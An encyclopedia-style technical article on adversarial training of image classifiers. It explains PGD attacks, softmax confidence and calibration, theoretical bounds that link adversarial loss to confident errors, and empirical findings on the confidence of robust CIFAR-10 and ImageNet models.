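# Model confidence after adversarial training as a signal of adversarial robustness

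## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and confidence

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that ordinary neural networks have this weakness. The most studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples instead of clean pictures.

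Adversarial training also changes a classifier's confidence, the number between 0 and 1 that it attaches to its answer. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* that after such training, a confident answer near real data is more likely to be correct, so low confidence can reveal an attacked image. This idea led to several defences and to attacks on those defences.

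### What the attacker may change

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so a photograph has 3,072 values.

A claim that a classifier is robust depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. The threat model usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm with radius 8/255. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may move every value in the picture up or down by as much as 8 steps out of 255. For example, a pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 may become 128, 56 and 203. A shift of 8 steps is about 3% of the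 full range (papers also write the radius as 0.03, or simply as 8), and on a patch of plain colour it looks like faint grain, if it shows at all. Each of the picture's 3,072 values can take 17 settings, unless it is already near 0 or 255, so the attacker can make roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures from one photograph, and a defender cannot check them one by one.

Other threat models differ in the norm or the radius. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A shift of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and would exceed that limit, but a large change to one pixel might stay within it. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, researchers mostly use ℓ∞ with radius 4/255. Norm-bounded threat models define a problem with a definite answer,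 but they leave out other things real attackers could do, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on the object.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters of a network, written θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that falls as the network gives the correct label y of picture x a higher probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average:

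$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of pictures and labels, and 𝒮 is the set of changes δ that the threat model permits. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change, and the defender chooses parameters that minimize the average of that loss. If this average were near zero, permitted changes could cause a large loss on only a few pictures, whichever attack produced them.

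Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Suppose one of the 3,072 values in a photograph of a cat is 120, the radius is 8 and the step size α is 2, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The attack begins at a random point within the radius, so the value may start at 123. The attack then computes the gradient of the loss on the label "cat" to find whether raising each value would raise the loss. If it would for this value, the value goes up by 2, to 125. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the ℓ∞ norm lets each value change by up to 8 regardless of how much the others change. All the other values also move by 2, up or down according to their own signs.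 The attack computes a fresh gradient at the new picture and takes the value to 127. The third step would make it 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection Π pulls it back to 128. By the fourth step, the sign may well have flipped because the rest of the picture has changed, in which case the value drops to 126. The attack stops after seven steps. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting picture, still labelled "cat", and the procedure repeats with the next batch.

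The loss has many separate peaks within the radius, and PGD could in principle get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack had altered them. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with lower clean accuracy. Ordinary training gives essentially no protection at this radius. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinarily trained network with 94.78%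 accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

### Logits, confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i and T, the temperature, is a positive number that divides all the logits first. Unless somebody changes it, T is 1. For a network with only three classes and the logits 4, 2 and 0, the arithmetic runs as follows.

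| | cat | dog | ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The answer is "cat" at both temperatures, since dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. The confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities, falls from 0.867 to 0.665. If the photograph shows a dog, the true-class probability is 0.117 at T = 1. A user sees the confidence but can't see the true-class probability without knowing the right answer. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability. It is 2.14 here and would be 0.14 if the photograph showed a cat. Adversarial training therefore acts directly on the true-class probability at attacked points, and affects the confidence only through its effect on that probability.

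Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a well calibrated classifier gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the expected calibration error, or ECE, as the common measure of departures from this. To compute it one sorts n answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

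$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. In one group of 60, its average confidence is 0.95 and 54 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.90. In the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and 24 are right, so its accuracy is 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

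In this example the classifier is overconfident in both bins. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes overconfidence as a general tendency of modern architectures, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration grew worse even as classification error fell. The 2017 paper recommends temperature scaling as a remedy that leaves accuracy unchanged. After training, one picks the single T that best fits some held-out data and divides all logits by it.

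None of this helps much against an attacker, because calibration is measured as an average over ordinary images, and an attacker chooses the image. A classifier could have an ECE of zero on clean images and still give a wrong answer with 95% confidence on every attacked one.

### Why ordinary confidence gives no warning

Ordinarily trained networks come close to that bad case. Wu and colleagues drew 300 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set and searched within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 around each for an input that the network misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, modified to keep searching until it reached that confidence. The search succeeded for 277 of the images on an ordinarily trained network and for 26 on an adversarially trained one. For the ordinarily trained network, they concluded with 90% certainty that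 at least 82% of all such images have a confident error nearby. The true share may be higher, because the search can miss errors that exist.

A confidence of 0.9 is also ordinary for such a network, which often gives 0.95 or more on clean test images that it gets right, according to Salvatore and colleagues. A user who looked only at confidence would have little reason to suspect the attacked picture. Their experiments suggest why confident errors are so easy to find. They started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a chosen class until the network's confidence in it passed 0.9. The resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072, against roughly 10 for real photographs of a class. If the region where the network confidently classifies pictures as cats fills almost the whole space of pictures, then any photograph of a truck lies close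 to it. Some of that 3,060 may come from the noise in which every sample began, since the procedure stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. But a second method, which yields only a lower bound, still gave at least 500 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

### The errors that remain

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. In practice, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right, so every published figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. The usual set is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to all the models it lists.

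*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 models on the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest of which dates from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model at radius 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ImageNet model at 4/255 has 78.80% and 62.12%. Both come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a component to the leading adversarially trained networks that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% on ImageNet. These gains deserve less trust than the rest of the robust accuracy, because the component has zero gradient over the range it flattens, which can mislead gradient-based attacks.

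Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter network on about a billion images. Its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same radius was 71.0%, higher than the leaderboard's figure.

Scale alone will probably not make networks fully robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the results of many training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimated that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in their small study, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. So part of the shortfall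 comes from the threat model rather than the networks. Even so, the best CIFAR-10 model falls well short of the human figure. An attacker can make it misclassify about a quarter of test images, and it classifies some 18% of all test images correctly only when they are not attacked. Adversarial training also still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

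Because so many errors remain, another signal that exposed some of them would be useful, and the model already reports its confidence with every answer. Any test of this signal has to account for how attackers would respond to it. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the picture near the boundary between two classes, where the two have almost equal probabilities and neither can be much above one half. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers would easily catch such pictures. But an attacker who knows about the rule will keep changing the picture until the model gives the wrong answer with enough confidence to pass.

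An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including any rejection rule. AutoAttack is not adaptive, because its four attacks search for a wrong label without taking a confidence threshold into account. The maintainers of RobustBench say that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, because each one has to fit its defence, and they accept adaptive results as a complement to their own. For a defence that relies on confidence, the adaptive result is what matters. The remaining questions are whether adversarial training makes confidence trustworthy near the data, and whether confidence stays trustworthy when the attacker knows that the defender is using it.

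## Why adversarial training should leave few confident errors

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture, with no separate term for confidence. Wu and colleagues proved that if this worst-case loss is low on average, few pictures can have a confident error nearby. The proof is short and uses no facts about neural networks. It is less clear whether it explains the behaviour of real networks, because their worst-case losses are not very low.

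This expectation rests on an assumption from semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training data have labels. The assumption is that photographs of one class lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pictures, and that the manifolds of different classes lie apart. An ideal classifier would be confident near the cat manifold and near the truck manifold, and unsure everywhere else. An attacker limited to a small radius could then move a photograph of a cat into the region where the classifier is unsure, but not into the region where it confidently answers "truck". In ordinary networks, by contrast, Salvatore and colleagues found that the confident regions extend in almost every direction.

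### Separation

Wu and colleagues turned the ideal into a property that one can test. A classifier F has (p, q, δ)-separation if

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\exists\, y'\neq y,\; x'\in N(x,\delta):\; F(x')_{y'}\ge p\,\big]\le q$$

Here N(x, δ) is the set of pictures within distance δ of x (so δ is now a radius, not a single change), and F(x′) with the subscript y′ is the probability that the classifier gives to class y′ at the picture x′. A picture x is bad if the classifier gives any class other than x's correct label a probability of at least p anywhere in N(x, δ). The share of bad pictures must not exceed q. With (0.9, 0.1, 8/255)-separation, for example, at most one picture in ten has a version within 8/255 that the classifier puts in a wrong class with a probability of 0.9 or more.

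Confident mistakes on clean images also count against separation, because each image belongs to its own neighbourhood. Errors with confidence below p do not count, however many there are. Predictions far from the data do not count either, so a classifier can have excellent separation and still label random noise as a cat with 99% confidence.

### The cost of a confident error

Let κ be the largest loss that an attacker can cause on a given picture, and let ρ be the average of κ over the data distribution. This ρ is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimize. For the cross-entropy loss, Proposition 1 of the paper gives

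$$\Pr[\text{bad}]\;\le\;\Pr\big[\kappa\ge-\log(1-p)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose p is 0.9 and a photograph of a cat is bad. Then the neighbourhood contains a version to which the classifier gives, say, "truck" with a probability of at least 0.9. The probabilities add up to 1, so "cat" gets at most 0.1 there. That makes the loss at least −log 0.1, or about 2.30. Since κ is the maximum over the neighbourhood, it can't be smaller than the loss at one point inside it. Every bad picture therefore has a κ of at least 2.30, which gives the first inequality.

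The second is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative. If 30% of pictures had a κ of at least 2.30, the average κ would be at least 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69, even if κ were zero for all the others. So if the average is ρ, the share of pictures with a κ of at least 2.30 is at most ρ/2.30.

With ρ = 1, the bound is 43% at p = 0.9 and 22% at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5 it is 144%, so it rules nothing out. The same proof works with a radius of zero, where κ is the loss on the clean picture. Ordinary training therefore limits confident errors too, but only on clean pictures.

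The argument works for any loss that falls as the true-class probability rises, but a steeper loss gives a tighter bound. Wu and colleagues compare the squared loss, which is the square of 1 minus the true-class probability. An error of confidence p then has a loss of at least p², and the bound becomes ρ/p², where ρ is now the average squared loss. Even complete certainty in a wrong class has a loss of only 1, so the bound never falls below ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the bound is 37% at p = 0.9 and still 31% at p = 0.99. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the true-class probability approaches zero, so its bound has no such floor.

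### Errors of low confidence cost little

Proposition 2 covers errors of any confidence. When a classifier misclassifies a picture, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, because otherwise it would have chosen the correct class. The loss is then at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the share of pictures that an attacker can cause it to misclassify is at most ρ/0.69.

This bound is weak, but no better one exists without further assumptions. For example, suppose the attacker can lower the true-class probability to exactly one half on half of all pictures, with a single wrong class taking the rest and winning the tie, while the classifier stays certain of the right answer on the other half. Then ρ is only 0.35, but the attacker succeeds on half of all pictures. For the same ρ, Proposition 1 limits errors of confidence 0.99 to 7.5%, because each one adds as much loss as 6.6 errors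 at the boundary. A network that has learned only a moderately good solution may therefore still make many errors, but most of them must be unsure. Wu and colleagues based their case for using confidence on this difference.

Later work on adversarial consistency also concerns low-confidence errors. A training loss is adversarially consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the share of successful attacks to its minimum, whatever the data distribution. Cross-entropy can fail this test. Suppose two classes have pictures so alike that the attacker can turn any picture into any other, and each label is a coin flip. The lowest possible adversarial loss is log 2. A classifier that answers "cat" with 50.1% confidence everywhere comes very close to that loss and is wrong half the time. If its answer changes to "dog" at just one picture, again with 50.1% confidence, the loss hardly moves,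 but the attacker can now make it wrong every time. Every error still has a confidence of 50.1%, so a confidence threshold would catch them all. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that earlier work had a counterexample for only one atypical distribution, and tries to characterize when consistency fails. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies how quickly the error falls as the loss falls.

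### The bound for trained networks

Applying Proposition 1 to real networks requires a measured ρ. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) report ρ for many CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They used PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts on 1,000 test images, and used AutoAttack to measure the robust error, which counts all images that are misclassified or successfully attacked. The two bounds below follow from their losses.

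| Network | Adversarial test loss | Bound at p = 0.9 | Bound at p = 0.99 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public network trained with extra unlabelled images | 1.02 | 44% | 22% | 40.8% |
| Public network trained on CIFAR-10 alone | 1.25 | 54% | 27% | 49.2% |
| Baseline of Stutz and colleagues, stopped early | 1.53 | 66% | 33% | 54.6% |
| The same baseline, trained to the end | 3.91 | none | 85% | 62.8% |
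| The same, with label smoothing | 2.12 | 92% | 46% | 61.2% |

The share of confident errors can't exceed the robust error. At p = 0.9 the theorem's bound is higher than the robust error for all of these networks, so it adds nothing. At p = 0.99 the bound is lower than the robust error in every row but the fourth. For the first two networks, the bound equals the robust error at a confidence of about 0.92.

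The last two rows are better evidence for the mechanism than for the bound. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards a target that leaves some probability for the wrong classes, cut the adversarial loss almost in half but hardly changed the robust error. Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern across their networks. Above a loss of about 2.3, which a classifier gets by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, a lower loss mainly means that errors are less confident. Below 2.3, it also means fewer errors. The loss thus responds to the most confident errors first, as one would expect from the difference between the two propositions.

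A low loss at one radius also does not guarantee robustness at a larger one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two networks adversarially trained at radii 0.1 and 0.2. Under an attack of radius 0.1, their final losses differed by only 0.052, but their accuracies at radius 0.2 were far apart.

### The test on 300 images

Wu and colleagues tested separation directly by running their search around 300 test images, with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.03. The adversarially trained network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained, had 26 bad images, compared with 277 for the ordinary network.

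To get from the sample to all images, they used Chebyshev's inequality. Each image is a yes-or-no trial, so the variance of the observed share over t images is at most 1/(4t), and the chance that this share is off by ε or more is at most

$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2 t}$$

For 300 images and ε = 0.1 that is 1/12, or about 8%, so the true share lies within 0.1 of the observed share with a probability of at least 0.9. Adding 0.1 to 26/300 gives an upper limit of 18.7% for the adversarially trained network. Subtracting 0.1 from 277/300 gives a lower limit of 82.3% for the ordinary network. By Proposition 1, a network with that many confident errors must have an adversarial loss of at least 1.9, however low its loss on clean images.

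The lower limit for the ordinary network is more trustworthy than the upper limit for the adversarially trained one. Chebyshev's inequality allows for an unlucky choice of images, but not for errors that the attack misses. Missed errors don't invalidate the lower limit, but they can make the upper limit too low, and the same paper contains evidence that the attack missed many. In their rejection experiment, Wu and colleagues ran a stronger PGD search on the adversarially trained network, with ten random starts and a separate attempt for each wrong label. At the same radius, it found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 around 29.7% of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly when clean. Since the network's clean accuracy is 87.3%, this is about 26% of all images, well above the upper limit of 14/75, or 18.7%. That figure therefore describes how often one attack succeeds and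 does not limit the true share of bad pictures. The gap between the networks is still large, with a share of at least about 26% for the adversarially trained network and at least 82% for the ordinary one.

### Gaps between the theorem and a trained network

The same weakness affects the bounds in the table. The theorem requires the true maximum of the loss around each picture, which PGD only approximates from below, so the measured ρ and any bound computed from it are too low by an unknown amount. The error can be large. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose large logits made the gradient vanish in almost every coordinate, so PGD was ineffective until the evaluators divided the logits by a constant.

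Training also relies on PGD. Wu and colleagues suspected that PGD searches only a small part of a neighbourhood of radius 0.03, so that training makes confidence reliable only in that part. They also suspected that a neighbourhood of this size is too large for any classifier to reach a low loss on all of it.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to doubt the second suspicion. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier could reach on a given set of images from two classes. If the neighbourhoods of a cat image and a horse image overlap, the attacker can turn both into the same image. The probabilities of "cat" and "horse" for that image add up to 1, so no classifier can be sure of both. They linked all pairs that overlap and minimized the average loss under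 these constraints. For 5,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, the minimum stayed at zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 4. Perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ radius have an ℓ2 norm of at most about 1.7, so these neighbourhoods do not overlap at that radius. This also fits the assumption that the manifolds lie apart, but the result holds only for the training images. The minimum rose as they added images, and in their experiments with artificial data, a finite sample made the problem look easier than it was, especially in higher dimensions.

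For real networks, the bound can be much weaker on new images than on training images. The fully trained baseline of Stutz and colleagues had an adversarial loss of 0.17 on training images, which limits errors with confidence of at least 0.9 to about 7% of those images. On test images its loss was 3.91, which is too high to put any limit on such errors. This is robust overfitting, in which the adversarial loss keeps falling on training images while it rises on test images.

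Even with the exact ρ, the bound would shrink slowly as p rises, because it depends on the logarithm of 1 − p. Each halving of the bound requires squaring 1 − p, which means raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.9999, then to 0.99999999. With ρ = 1, guaranteeing that at most 10% of pictures are bad would require a confidence of 0.99995. A defender who set the threshold that high might accept few answers.

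### Correct answers may lose confidence too

Separation is easy to achieve if the classifier doesn't have to be useful. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every picture never makes a confident error, but it never gives a confident correct answer either.

Wu and colleagues write that confidence provably distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones, which is a stronger claim than separation. It requires most confident answers to be right, but Proposition 1 limits only the share of all pictures that can get a confident wrong answer. For example, the second network in the table has a bound of 27% at p = 0.99. If 30% of the pictures it receives get a confidence that high, the bound would allow nine out of ten of those answers to be wrong.

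A very low ρ would close this gap. Since −log 0.9 is about 0.105, Markov's inequality implies that the true-class probability stays above 0.9 throughout the neighbourhood for all but at most a fraction ρ/0.105 of pictures. If ρ = 0.01, this holds for more than 90% of pictures. The networks in the table have losses of 1 or more, and at that level the bound doesn't guarantee it for any pictures.

Real networks can be accurate but very unsure. Stutz and colleagues measured a public network by Pang and colleagues that classifies 85% of clean test images correctly but has an average clean loss of 1.84, which corresponds to a typical true-class probability of about 0.16. Its adversarial loss is 1.98, so under Proposition 1 it could make errors with confidence 0.9 near as many as 86% of the images. It probably makes hardly any such errors, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would also reject almost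 all its correct answers.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason why adversarial training should lower confidence in general. They consider two classes, A and B, and unlimited data. At a given picture, let z be the true probability that the label is A, and α the probability that the classifier gives to A. Ordinary training with cross-entropy leads to α = z. Now let an attacker shift the classifier's output by up to β towards the wrong class. The expected loss becomes

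$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which one can rewrite as

$$\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right)$$

The classifier's best response to the attacker is to shrink the distance between each probability and one half by the same factor. If z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the classifier should give A a probability of 0.77 on the clean picture, although the label is A 95% of the time.

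The derivation treats β as fixed, but β depends on the network and so changes during training. Where the neighbourhoods of different classes do not overlap, as in the training images that Bhagoji and colleagues examined, a sufficiently flexible classifier could bring β to zero and keep α = z. The result of Ledda and colleagues therefore applies best to networks whose outputs attackers can still change, which include all those in the table. It gives a reason to expect low confidence from these networks, but it doesn't show that every robust classifier must have low confidence.

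## How confident adversarially trained classifiers are in practice

Measurements on CIFAR-10 support the prediction that adversarial training lowers confidence. Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones whether they are right or wrong, and on clean images most of them have lower confidence than accuracy. Under PGD attacks, their confidence is a far better indicator of errors than that of ordinary networks, but this is not the case on clean images.

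### A comparison of 71 robust models

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, took 71 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The models classify images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet or CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. For each architecture, they added a counterpart that had never trained on adversarial examples or extra data. They recorded each model's answers and confidence on clean images and on images altered by PGD or Square. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, makes random changes within a budget and stops when the label flips.

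Overconfidence here means the average confidence of wrong answers, and underconfidence means 1 minus the average confidence of right answers. An ideal classifier would score zero on both. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident overall, but the relative gap between their confidence in right and wrong answers was larger. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust networks were still more confident in their right answers. The results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

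The calibration errors in the same paper are harder to use. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the paper gives an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones, and under PGD it gives 0.68 and 0.27. But an accurate, confident network can't have an ECE of 0.67 under the usual definition. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the larger of the error rate and the amount by which confidence falls short of 1. The ECE therefore can't exceed the sum of their averages, which is 0.10 for a network with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.95. The paper's formula has an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent would give most of the weight to the worst bins, which may explain the 0.67.

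### Underconfidence on clean images

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, used the usual ECE with 15 bins and found the opposite order. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network had an ECE of 4%, while the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 21%. Nearly all of the robust networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. The one exception was trained with a method that maximizes each image's distance from the decision boundary instead of using a fixed radius. A network by Pang and colleagues had the highest ECE, 70%. This is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' measurements of another network by the same group, which was accurate but had very low confidence.

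A likely reason is that adversarial training fits confidence to attacked images. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label is correct. If a network classifies 60% of attacked training images correctly, and its outputs can't separate those images from the rest, its loss is lowest when its confidence is about 0.6. The clean version of an image usually lies farther from the decision boundary, so the network is more confident on it. But nothing in the loss raises that confidence to match the accuracy on clean images, which may be 87%.

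Lower confidence is more appropriate on images that networks misclassify more often. CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions that no attacker chose. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training substantially improved calibration on it. Networks trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks had expected calibration errors of 10.8% and 10.5%. After temperature scaling, these fell to 6.7% and 5.8%, compared with 11.3% for an ordinary network.

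Temperature scaling can correct much of the underconfidence by using a temperature below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.84. *RobustBench* searched a grid of temperatures for each network and kept the one with the lowest ECE. This greatly narrowed the gap between robust and ordinary networks but did not close it. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did somewhat better. One had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network, and another reached 1.00% after rescaling, compared with 1.11%. A more recent method, *LiST* (2026), adjusts calibration during training and reports well calibrated robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

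A temperature chosen on clean images may not be right for attacked ones. In the two-class example, confidence in a wrong answer under attack also rises from 0.7 to 0.84. A single temperature can make confidence match both the high accuracy on clean images and the much lower accuracy on attacked ones only if the network's confidence already drops by the right amount under attack.

Temperature also complicates comparisons between models. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) studied training methods that add unrelated images, on which the network should be unsure. Because these images made up half of the training data, the networks were underconfident on ordinary test images. The paper therefore argues that one must rescale each model before comparing confidence values. Grabinski and colleagues compared raw softmax confidences, so part of the difference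 they found may be due to scale. Temperature can also distort measurements of robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that simple temperature calibration removed much of the apparent robustness of some overconfident models.

### How training methods change confidence

Even within a single ordinary network, confidence is less reliable for images that are easy to attack. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sorted images by the size of the smallest change found to flip the predicted label. The network was overconfident on the most easily attacked images, while its expected calibration error (ECE) on the hardest ones was close to zero. The trend generally held on ImageNet, but there the network was relatively well calibrated on the most easily attacked images.

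Adversarial training changes how the true-class probability responds to an attack. Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, plotted this response for one CIFAR-10 photograph, using the measure

$$1+\frac{\log f_y(x+\delta)}{\log m}$$

where $f_y$ is the true-class probability and m is the number of classes. The measure is 1 for complete certainty in the true class and 0 when the true class gets only 1/m. For an ordinary network it dropped sharply after a tiny perturbation. For three networks trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it held up for small perturbations before it declined. A single image doesn't allow a ranking of the three, but the contrast with the ordinary network fits the results on whole datasets.

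TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lowers confidence more directly. It applies the ordinary loss to the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and the attacked output:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A common value for its weight β is 6. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is 0.11, the divergence is 0.55, and the total is 3.4. If the network divided all its logits by 4, the two probabilities would become 0.63 and 0.47. The ordinary loss would rise to 0.46, but the divergence would fall to 0.05 and the total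 to 0.76. On images where an attacker can still change the network's answer, smaller logits therefore lower the TRADES loss, even though the attacked answer is wrong in both cases.

Label smoothing sets a level of confidence above which the training loss rises. One version gives a weight of 0.9 to the correct label and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, so the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

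### Robust overfitting

Long training can make an adversarially trained network overconfident again. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that the error on attacked test images reaches its minimum before training ends and then rises. Ordinary networks can usually keep training without this problem. The rise occurred with PGD training, faster single-step methods and TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the error curves but did not prevent it.

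As a network memorizes its training set, its accuracy on attacked training images approaches 100%, and the confidence that minimizes the training loss approaches 1. If what the network memorized does not generalize to test images, it will be too confident on them. In the baseline of Stutz and colleagues, the adversarial test loss more than doubled between early stopping and the end of training, while the robust error rose much less. Most of the extra loss must therefore come from lower true-class probabilities on images that an attacker could already make the network misclassify.

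It is less clear whether overconfidence causes robust overfitting or only accompanies it. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) found that networks from the last epoch of training were more overconfident than those from the best epoch, and suggests that this overconfidence may itself reduce robustness. However, label smoothing made Stutz and colleagues' fully trained baseline much less overconfident while hardly changing its robust error. If overconfidence were the main cause, robust error would probably have fallen more.

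*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes robust overfitting to training images that the network can't learn to classify robustly, and tests this by shuffling their labels. The network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy declined in the same way as with correct labels, so the decline doesn't depend on what the labels say. Shuffling labels among the learnable images gave a clearly different result. Memorized noise is therefore a better supported explanation for robust overfitting than overconfidence, which is probably a consequence of the memorization.

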